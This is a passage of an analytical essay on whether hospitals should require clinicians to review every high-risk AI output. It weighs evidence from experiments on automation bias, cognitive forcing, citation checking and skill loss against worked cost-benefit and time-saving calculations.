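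A reviewer may also know things that bear on the decision even if the output is correct. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) quotes a commentary that makes this point, by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard. Real patients often differ from those in clinical trials because they have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or other goals. Parsons and Rodman conclude that departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine". For example, software might correctly report that an operation gives a frail patient the best chance of surviving five years, when the patient mainly wants to spend the next few months at home.

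Developers can narrow this gap by giving a system access to the notes or letting it question the patient, but they can't close it while staff know things they don't write down. Liu and colleagues point out that doctors record their diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected.

The reviewer can always refuse an output, but a refusal is only as good as the reasons behind it. Ordering a test is different because, if the result comes back in time, the output was checkable after all and the reviewer's role was to get it checked. A hospital could also do this without a reviewer, for instance by ordering an echocardiogram for every patient whose heart sound the software labels abnormal.

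### When the system is more accurate than its reviewer

Premise 4 is harder to defend if the system diagnoses better than the person reviewing it. The most striking evidence for this is a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 and announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), simulates a panel of clinicians who decide together what to ask a patient and which tests to order, and it updates its working diagnosis as the answers arrive.

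Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on SDBench, a set of simulated cases that includes 304 complex ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

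A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed would get exactly the score they get alone, which is 36% on the complex cases. For the emergency figures, suppose as an illustration that physicians were equally likely to be right whether or not the system was. In 100 cases, only the physician would be right about 9 times and only the system about 42 times, so when they disagreed, the system would be right more than four times as often. In reality, hard cases are probably hard for both, which would make the ratio even worse for the physician.

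But review could save the patients in those 9 cases, if the physician knew when to insist. Reviewing a diagnosis is also a different task from producing one. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still see that it doesn't fit the patient. The study compared the system with physicians working individually, so it did not measure how well they would have reviewed the system's answers.

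EconoTimes notes that the comparison also included no specialist teams and did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians were generalists. Specialists would presumably do better on cases in their own field.

The simulation, SDBench, also differs from a hospital. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes a program called the Gatekeeper that supplies test results. If the system orders a test that the original case did not report, the Gatekeeper can make up a plausible result. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a paper on testing AI with real emergency chest-pain cases, adds that doctors write published cases after they know the diagnosis and that journals choose them for their teaching value. None of the benchmarks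 it reviews, including SDBench, reports missed urgent conditions separately, so a missed heart attack counts the same as a missed rash in the total score.

Another 2026 *Science* study, on a language model's clinical reasoning, has similar limits. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model gave second opinions on diagnosis and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients.

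These limits leave the size of the system's lead on a ward uncertain, but they give little reason to think that a generalist's own diagnosis would correct the system's. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the system is the better diagnostician, the case for review has to rest on what the reviewer knows that isn't in the record, or on the claim about responsibility.

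Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study would use real patients instead of simulated cases. Because the physicians would make their evaluations independently, it would not show whether a physician who reviews the system's answer improves it.

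### Whether someone has to answer for the decision

Liu and colleagues argue that even if AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Their case for human endorsement therefore doesn't depend on reviewers catching errors. Parsons and Rodman take much the same view of medicine. They expect AI to keep getting better at diagnosis and think the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision.

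One of their reasons is that a clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim and their commentary is an opinion piece. If it is true, accountable reviewers should make better decisions than unaccountable ones, which researchers could test. But a clinician who fears blame might also order unnecessary tests, or approve whatever the software recommends because that is easier to defend.

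The other reason is moral. Some outputs address questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether a very frail patient should have major surgery, so someone has to choose, no matter how accurate the software is.

The claim about responsibility is strong for these outputs but weaker for example C, where the heart is either diseased or not. The family of a patient who died after a wrong label would want someone to answer for it, but someone can answer for the label without having approved it. Li and colleagues mention a chatbot that wrongly told an Air Canada passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to answer for the chatbot, whether or not an employee had approved the message. A hospital could likewise answer for its software without a doctor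 approving each output.

A supporter can reply that a hospital's compensation is a poor substitute for a doctor who made the decision and can explain it. That is a fair point if the doctor has reasons to give. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it. Li and colleagues require that whoever signs off have the evidence, time and powers to act, and warn that operators without them risk taking a disproportionate share of the blame. When nobody can check an output, the reviewer lacks that evidence. The doctor can still answer for relying on the tool for this patient, but hardly for whether the label was right.

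In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li and colleagues argue that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise an AI system's goals, but they accept that machines can take over routine checks and decisions. This is a weaker defence of the rule than the paper's title suggests. They list medical sign-off among the tasks that need a final human signature, but only "where governing rules require an answerable person". Because that applies only where such a rule already exists, it can't justify adopting one.

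### What review gains, in numbers

Premise 5 compares the benefit of review with its cost. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and H the harm from acting on a wrong one. The reviewer catches a share s of the wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects a share f of the correct ones. Each mistaken rejection costs K, and each review costs c, which here stands for a cost and not for the probability of catching an error. Compared with accepting every output, the average gain from review is

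gain = e × s × H − (1 − e) × f × K − c.

The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, the second is the harm from mistaken rejections, and the third is the reviewer's time. The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong output prevents all the harm it would have caused.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that e = 0.05, H = 100, K = 10, c = 0.5 and f = 0.05. Mistaken rejections then subtract 0.475 per output and the review subtracts 0.5, so the gain is 5s − 0.975.

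| Share of errors caught (s) | Gain per output |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.025 |
| 0.195 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.725 |

With these numbers, review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches at least about one error in five. That is easy for a pharmacist with the prescription open, but may be hard for a clinician who can't hear what the software detected.

The last row describes a reviewer who can't tell right from wrong, because the reviewer rejects 5% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. Such a reviewer can never do better than a fixed policy. Accepting everything costs e × H per output, and rejecting everything costs (1 − e) × K. If the reviewer rejects the same share r of both wrong and correct outputs, the cost is

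(1 − r) × e × H + r × (1 − e) × K + c.

Without c, this is a weighted average of the costs of the two fixed policies, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. In the example, accepting everything costs 5 and rejecting everything costs 9.5. Using the reviewer in the last row costs 5.225 plus 0.5 for the review, or 5.725, which is 0.725 more than accepting everything.

Observing the patient closely, instead of acting on the output or ignoring it, can be better than both fixed policies. Suppose observation adds a burden of 2 and prevents four-fifths of the expected harm of 5. The total is then 2 + 1 = 3, which is less than 5. This works even if nobody can tell which outputs are wrong. But if close observation is the best response to every such output, the hospital can write it into a protocol and doesn't need a separate decision each time.

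The comparison with rejecting everything matters most when the harm is very large. If H is 1,000, rejecting everything, which amounts to not using the tool, gains 40.5 over accepting everything. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors gains 29.025, and the reviewer who can't tell right from wrong gains 1.525. A reviewer would have to catch about 83% of errors to make the tool worth keeping. If a hospital compared review only with no review, either reviewer would seem worthwhile, and the hospital would miss that not using the tool is better.

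The case for review weakens as AI systems make fewer errors. With the original numbers and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the gain from review falls to zero when about one output in 60 is wrong. If reviewers also become less vigilant as errors become rarer, as AHRQ warns, the gain reaches zero at a higher error rate.

### Oversight that keeps a flawed tool in use

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm even if each review seems harmless. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do this effectively, but Green finds that the evidence mostly suggests they can't. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints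 about a tool by pointing to the human who has the final say, instead of fixing the tool or dropping it. Vendors and agencies can also shift the blame to that human.

The example with H = 1,000 shows how this could happen in a hospital acting in good faith. The hospital measures the effect of its reviewers, finds a gain of about 29 per output, and concludes that the tool is safe with a human in the loop. Without the reviewers, the harm would have been obvious enough for the hospital to drop the tool, which would have been better for patients.

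Green proposes instead that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. This reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the mandatory validation rule, the hospital relies on the reviewer unless someone shows that review has failed.

One reply to Green is that overseers might do better with more time. Green says they often handle many cases on a tight schedule, in remarks reproduced in a university news item (Hindi 2025, *Green*). More time would help a doctor compare a summary with a long record, but it wouldn't help anyone hear an inaudible heart sound. Another reply is that Green writes about government, and clinicians may have more relevant training than the officials who oversee a benefits algorithm. However, AHRQ has similar doubts about clinicians.

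Defenders of medical AI seem to think their strongest reply is that dropping a flawed tool can also kill patients. If a system correctly diagnoses 80% of emergency cases and the physicians 47%, a hospital that rejects it over its 20% error rate may do more harm than good. But Green's argument doesn't require the hospital to reject it. A tool that does better than the available alternative could pass the test of justification, and the hospital would then defend its use by citing the tool's record, without relying on a reviewer who may add nothing.

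### Why the review would be mandatory

The first five premises support reviewing outputs when review helps. Only premise 6 supports making review compulsory for every high-risk output that nobody can check. Clinicians could instead choose which outputs to review, and they might choose the ones they know something useful about.

With the same invented numbers, suppose that reviewers have useful knowledge about one output in five, and that they catch 60% of the errors among those outputs and 5% among the rest. Reviewing everything then loses 0.175 per output on average, because the losses from reviewing the other outputs exceed the gains from reviewing the ones they know about. Reviewing only the outputs they know about would gain 0.405. Compulsory review of everything breaks even when reviewers have useful knowledge about roughly 26% of outputs.

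The result changes if such knowledge is more common and clinicians often skip reviews they should do. If they know something useful about half of the outputs, compulsory review gains 0.65 per output. If they could choose which outputs to review, and skipped half of the useful reviews and all of the useless ones, the gain would be only about 0.51. Premise 6 therefore depends on how often reviewers have something to contribute and how well they recognise when they do. A hospital could estimate both in a trial.

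Supporters of a compulsory rule can point out that busy clinicians are likely to skip optional reviews at the worst times. AHRQ, like the FDA, warns that time pressure worsens automation bias, so a rushed doctor may see no need to review an output that deserves it. But a compulsory rule adds reviews to the same doctor's workload. The doctor must sign off on the output but may still do so without thinking about it.

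Liu and colleagues offer a different answer to the concern that human validation will become a bottleneck. They want experts to validate reusable pieces of knowledge, with more scrutiny for higher stakes, so that one engineer's work can serve 99 others. A hospital could validate general statements this way, such as "patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly." But the rule requires a judgment that a particular output is fit to act on for a particular patient, and the hospital couldn't reuse that judgment.

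A compulsory rule has one advantage that doesn't depend on how well people review. If every output needs a recorded decision, the hospital can find the outputs that nobody approved and count how often each reviewer overrides the system. If review is optional, an output that a doctor considered and accepted may look the same in the records as one that nobody opened.

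## Whether clinicians catch the errors

A hospital can't tell from an AI system's override rate whether reviewers reject the right outputs. Measuring that requires knowing the correct answers in advance. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers show clinicians wrong AI suggestions, usually ones they planted themselves, and see how the clinicians respond.

### A heart-sound classifier that fails

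In the experiment closest to example C, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, November 2026). The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

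Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The recordings did not get harder. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly. From the second block on, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of errors that participants rejected. This is not much better than chance, because there were only two possible labels and someone guessing at random would have rejected half of the errors.

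Participants also did badly when the system was working well. In the first block, they scored 81% with the AI's help, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. They must therefore have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct labels, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

Most participants did not notice the collapse in the system's reliability. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

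A real malfunction would probably be subtler than a slide to zero within 40 recordings. But a doctor on a ward could examine the patient, and cardiologists might do better than students, although experience made no difference in this small sample. Still, these participants had more information than the reviewer in example C, because a trained listener can hear a murmur.

### Forming a view first

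A popular remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it, meaning they adjust too little from that starting point. Working through the case beforehand should make this less likely.

Schlicker and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half of their participants to answer before seeing the AI's label. They expected this to help, but overall the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, the participants who answered first did worse, with 52% correct against 65% for the others. Their first answers had been more accurate than that, so some of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Because each group had 24 people and the result was the opposite of the prediction, the study is better evidence that cognitive forcing does little than that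 it does harm.

The order in which the physician and the AI give their opinions can also matter because the physician's opinion may anchor a language model's output. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then looked more closely at 58 exchanges. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's suggestions 48% of the time when it had been given them, compared with 3% when it had not.

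A physician who enters three suspected diagnoses into an AI and gets the same three back has learned very little, though it may feel like a second opinion. To get an independent opinion, the physician would have to form a view and not share it with the AI. Bihorac, an academic physician, suggests that hospitals ask vendors to demonstrate a process in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and to show what happens when the two disagree.

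A clinician's first view may also be wrong. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI voices in self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated what percentage of a sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers named false confirmation. Cognitive forcing can't prevent this, because it has clinicians form a first view, which the AI's output can then confirm.

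### Wrong advice in fluent text

Unlike a one-word heart-sound label, a language model's answer also includes reasons, which the model can make up. One written case in a trial in Pakistan described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity. Bihorac recounts that the researchers had planted this error and that the physicians had never been given an electromyogram.

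*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

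Three other physicians, who did not know who was in which group, scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given the original suggestions and 73.3% in the group given the flawed set. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's figure includes three cases with unaltered suggestions. If that group matched the first group's 90.5% on those three, it was right in about 62% of the altered cases.

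These physicians often reached the right diagnosis despite bad advice, but they lost perhaps three correct diagnoses in every ten cases where the advice was flawed. The trial can't show whether they would have done better without advice, because every physician had access to AI. It also can't show much about the effect of AI training because, as Bihorac points out, everyone took the course, so there is no untrained group for comparison. However, Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, interprets the trial as evidence that training made no difference.

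Naming the right diagnosis is also easier than finding an error in a text, because a physician can reach the diagnosis without noticing the error. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians had to spot false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. This is a problem for a rule that applies only to high-risk outputs, since its supporters might reasonably hope that people read more carefully when a patient's life depends on it. The encounters were simulated, though, and more experienced doctors may well do better.

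Example A, the drafted reply about methotrexate, is a text of this sort. Schlicker and colleagues say that doctors tend to adopt AI recommendations instead of questioning them, and their evidence includes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues on AI in messages between primary care practices and their patients. Danielle Bitterman, who works on AI-drafted replies at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, has warned that clinicians who come to rely on language models could miss errors that hurt patients. A reviewer can compare the methotrexate draft with the prescription, but a courteous, well-organised reply that says "daily" doesn't prompt the reviewer to open the prescription.

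### Whether seeing the AI's reasons helps

If reviewers accept bad advice because they can't see what it is based on, showing them might help. The best-known test of this predates the current language models. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states cases of acute respiratory failure. According to Bihorac, the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises the study in the same way. The result fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations are useful only when they help people verify the answer.

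Showing clinicians a model's written reasoning has not worked much better. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a study in which physicians tried to diagnose rare blood diseases, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, physicians' second attempts were often no better or worse than their first, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000. Yet the physicians also tended to rate the biased answers poorly. Perhaps they sensed a problem but had no better diagnosis to offer.

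*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry among 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Citations ought to be more useful, because a reader can follow them to evidence outside the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each citation supported it, and gave a final answer. The researchers did not plant any errors in CORA's answers.

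The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which is a real benefit. The paper's counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians did as reviewers of CORA:

| | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician's final answer was right** | 577 | 31 |
| **Physician's final answer was wrong** | 67 | 61 |

In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians were right in 48 (52%) before they saw its answer and in about 34% afterward. Where CORA was right, they ended up wrong in about 10% of decisions. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better to accept every answer. With the invented costs used earlier to test premise 5, the benefits of review at these rates would only just cover its costs.

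Chanda and colleagues focus on the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them, so they did not defer blindly, but the citations made a large difference. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, and in only 8 of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support it.

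The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. Some physicians may have seen support in a citation because the answer had already convinced them. Still, the pattern makes sense if checking a citation verifies less than it appears to. Ashoo divides the verification of an AI answer into three steps: whether the sources exist and contain what the model claims, whether the model has interpreted them properly, and whether its conclusion follows from all the sources for this patient. A physician can do the first step by following a link. The third is close to working out the answer from scratch, so it is the step a busy reviewer will most likely skip.

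### When outcomes contradict the system

Reviewers might miss individual errors but still learn over time that a system is unreliable, since they see what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the drug had the same effect in both groups. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

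Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovery with the drug / without it** | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| **"Highly sensitive" patients treated** | 89% | 78% |
| **"Less sensitive" patients treated** | 56% | 37% |
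| **Rating for "highly sensitive" patients** | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| **Rating for "less sensitive" patients** | 51 | 47.2 |
| **Correct rating for both groups** | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them at the end. In the second experiment they also concluded that a useless drug worked fairly well.

In the first experiment, the doctors' own decisions made the AI's labels look right to anyone who counted recoveries under each label. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, because the doctors treated more of the first group. A doctor had to compare only the treated patients to see the error, since they recovered equally often in both groups.

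That can't explain why doctors in the second experiment who gave more doses tended to rate the drug more highly, because 70% of patients recovered whatever the doctor did. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, in which people who often give a treatment and often see recoveries credit the treatment.

Some deference was reasonable, because these doctors knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that this explains whom the doctors treated, but not how they rated the drug, since they could all see the recoveries. Real doctors can also consult guidelines, colleagues and patient histories, but they rarely get an immediate and unambiguous result for every patient, as these doctors did. With the deterioration score in example B, the result comes late and treatment obscures it, so learning from experience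 should be harder on a ward than it was for these doctors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The experiments show that reviewers miss errors, but they provide less evidence about why. Anchoring is probably part of the reason. AHRQ describes a related effect, functional fixedness, in which a clinician who sees a plausible diagnosis on the screen is less likely to think of rarer ones. Clinicians may scrutinize a suggestion even less if it matches what they already suspected.

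*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent writing makes clinicians more likely to miss AI errors. The review calls this effect plausible, and many people assume it exists because confident prose suggests a confident expert. A test would need to compare how clinicians respond to the same wrong advice in polished and clumsy versions.

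People also correct fewer AI errors when correcting them takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer, although Vinas and colleagues found no such effect among the doctors they studied. In a hospital, clinicians can often accept a draft with one click but have to write a new draft if they reject it.

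A good track record can also make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

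An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and it gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious. If one output in a thousand were wrong and a reviewer saw 20 a day, the reviewer would encounter an error about once every 50 working days. If the reviewer missed it, nothing would show that the review had failed. Laboratory studies can hardly reproduce this, because participants would have to review correct outputs for weeks before seeing a wrong one.

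When an AI output omits something, such as an allergy from a discharge summary, the reviewer has no wrong statement to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and monitoring work follow wrong advice from automated systems and also overlook problems the systems fail to flag. Most of the experiments on clinicians planted wrong suggestions rather than omissions, and clinicians would probably catch fewer omissions than those results suggest.

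### Where review did catch errors

Some reviewers have done much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. In 5,264 readings with AI, pathologists went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one 477 times (9.1%) and lost accuracy 32 times (0.6%). In 12 of those 32 readings, they had adopted a wrong answer from the AI.

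The harm rate of 12 in 5,264 is very low, but it doesn't measure how often pathologists missed the AI's errors. That would require dividing by the number of wrong AI answers, which may have been small. In another 428 readings, the pathologist was apparently wrong both with and without AI. If the AI was also wrong in some of those, the pathologist failed to catch the error, but it isn't counted as harm because the pathologist's answer without AI was already wrong.

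*Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from routine electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. They apparently rejected the rest of the errors, which is better than the dermatologists or the radiologists did.

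In both cases the clinicians could examine the evidence themselves. A pathologist can look at the tissue, and a doctor trained in ECGs can see on the trace whether the beats are irregular. Similarly, in the 23 of 25 dermatology decisions where physicians kept the right answer, they could see that the cited sources did not support CORA. Review therefore worked best where the reviewer could check the output. These results support human review in general but offer little support for a rule about outputs that reviewers can't check. They also suggest that a hospital may gain more by giving reviewers something to check against than by telling them to be vigilant. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also consider human vigilance unreliable and recommend designing systems to support it.

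### Loss of skill

Reviewers may catch fewer errors after years of working with AI. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who always reads scans with an algorithm's help and gradually becomes less able to read them without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study, conducted at several centres, of whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after exposure to AI. Schlicker and colleagues cite it for the concern that long reliance on an accurate system can erode a doctor's diagnostic skills and confidence. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to its findings.

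Patients may still benefit overall. Knowable Magazine reports that an analysis of 43 trials concluded that colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps than those without. If so, a loss of skill would matter mainly when the AI is unavailable or wrong. But reviewers need the skill that would have faded to catch wrong outputs, and they get less practice at this as the system improves.

Relying on AI may weaken doctors' memory as well as their skill. People remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ points out that doctors who leave their notes to software may therefore recall fewer details about their patients. This would weaken one of the more promising reasons for having a human reviewer, which is that the doctor knows things about the patient that the system doesn't.

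AI doesn't always make people worse at working alone. Bihorac describes a preprint that analyzed results from 389 fourth-year medical students in China, who diagnosed one difficult case a week after AI access ended. Of those who had started with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. One case is thin evidence, and the study tested students who were still acquiring the skill, so it doesn't show whether doctors would lose it. But the result suggests that the effect depends on how much thinking the tool leaves to its user. Similarly, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that forming a view before seeing the AI's output may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes extra time and did not improve accuracy in their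 experiment.

### From planted errors to routine care

The drops in accuracy in these experiments depend on how many errors the researchers planted. In the trial in Pakistan, where half of one group's suggestions were wrong, physicians named the right diagnosis about 14 percentage points less often. If only one in 20 had been wrong and physicians had been just as easily misled, the drop would have been about 1.4 points. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect its own accuracy to fall nearly as much as in these experiments. The share of errors that reviewers catch is more relevant to the rule, but it might also change if errors were rarer.

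Laboratory studies also leave out much of what protects patients. A doctor on a ward can talk to the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and a pharmacist or nurse may catch what the doctor missed. But the doctor may also be tired, interrupted and in a hurry, so Schlicker and colleagues expect oversight to be harder in practice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real consultations, in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of doctors without PreA. This suggests that the doctors didn't simply copy its assessments, since copying should have made their notes different. The researchers also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the trial doesn't show how the doctors handled a wrong assessment.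 They may have weighed the chatbot's text carefully, agreed with it anyway or barely read it.

The experiments differ most from the situations the rule covers in their choice of cases. Researchers need to know the truth to score an answer, and they usually give participants enough information to work it out. The test results for the woman with drooping eyelids included the antibodies for myasthenia gravis, and anyone who looked could see that the case had no electromyogram. A reviewer with enough skill and time could have checked these outputs, but many participants still got them wrong. Reviewers probably catch an even smaller share of the errors in outputs that cannot be checked, and researchers would have to wait for each patient's outcome to measure that share.

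## What mandatory review costs in time and delay

Hospitals often buy AI tools to save clinicians' time, and reviewing the output uses some of that time up. Let D be the time a clinician needs to do a task without AI, R the time the clinician needs to review the AI's version, and r the share of outputs that the clinician rejects and redoes from scratch. The average saving per output is

time saved = D − R − r × D.

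Suppose a doctor can write a visit note in eight minutes or review an AI tool's draft in three, and has to rewrite one draft in ten from scratch. The tool then saves an average of 8 − 3 − 0.8 = 4.2 minutes per note. If review took 7.2 minutes, the tool would save no time.

When the reviewer can check an output, the review time R is often much smaller than D, the time needed to do the task without the software, because comparing a dose with a prescription is quicker than writing a reply. When there is nothing to compare the output with, the reviewer can evaluate it only by working out an answer independently. To judge a software recommendation to operate on a frail patient, a surgeon has to examine the patient, read the history and find out what the patient wants. The surgeon would do the same work without the software, so R is about as large as D and the software no longer saves time.

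Examples B and C don't fit the formula well, because the software does something nobody did before. Nurses weren't forecasting the night's emergencies from every blood result on the ward, and doctors can't label a heart sound from inaudible features. Any review of these outputs is therefore extra work that has to be justified by better care.

A large time saving on outputs that nobody can check is a bad sign, because it probably means that reviewers accept them without working out their own answers.

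If a ward doctor must approve 60 AI outputs a day and each takes three minutes to review properly, the reviews take three hours. A hospital that sets aside only 20 minutes and still requires all 60 approvals has in effect chosen to give each output 20 seconds. That is longer than the second or two that some insurers' doctors have reportedly spent on each sign-off, but it's hardly enough to open the patient's record. The doctor could review six outputs properly in the same 20 minutes, but the hospital would have to stop requiring approval for the other 54.

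### Drafted messages and visit notes

Measurements from working hospitals suggest that the savings on text are small. At Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians who received AI drafts like the one in example A. The clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and spent as long on their messages as before, although they reported feeling less burdened. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with access to drafts spent about 22% more time reading and no less time replying. Their replies were also about 18% longer. (The paper is *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*.)

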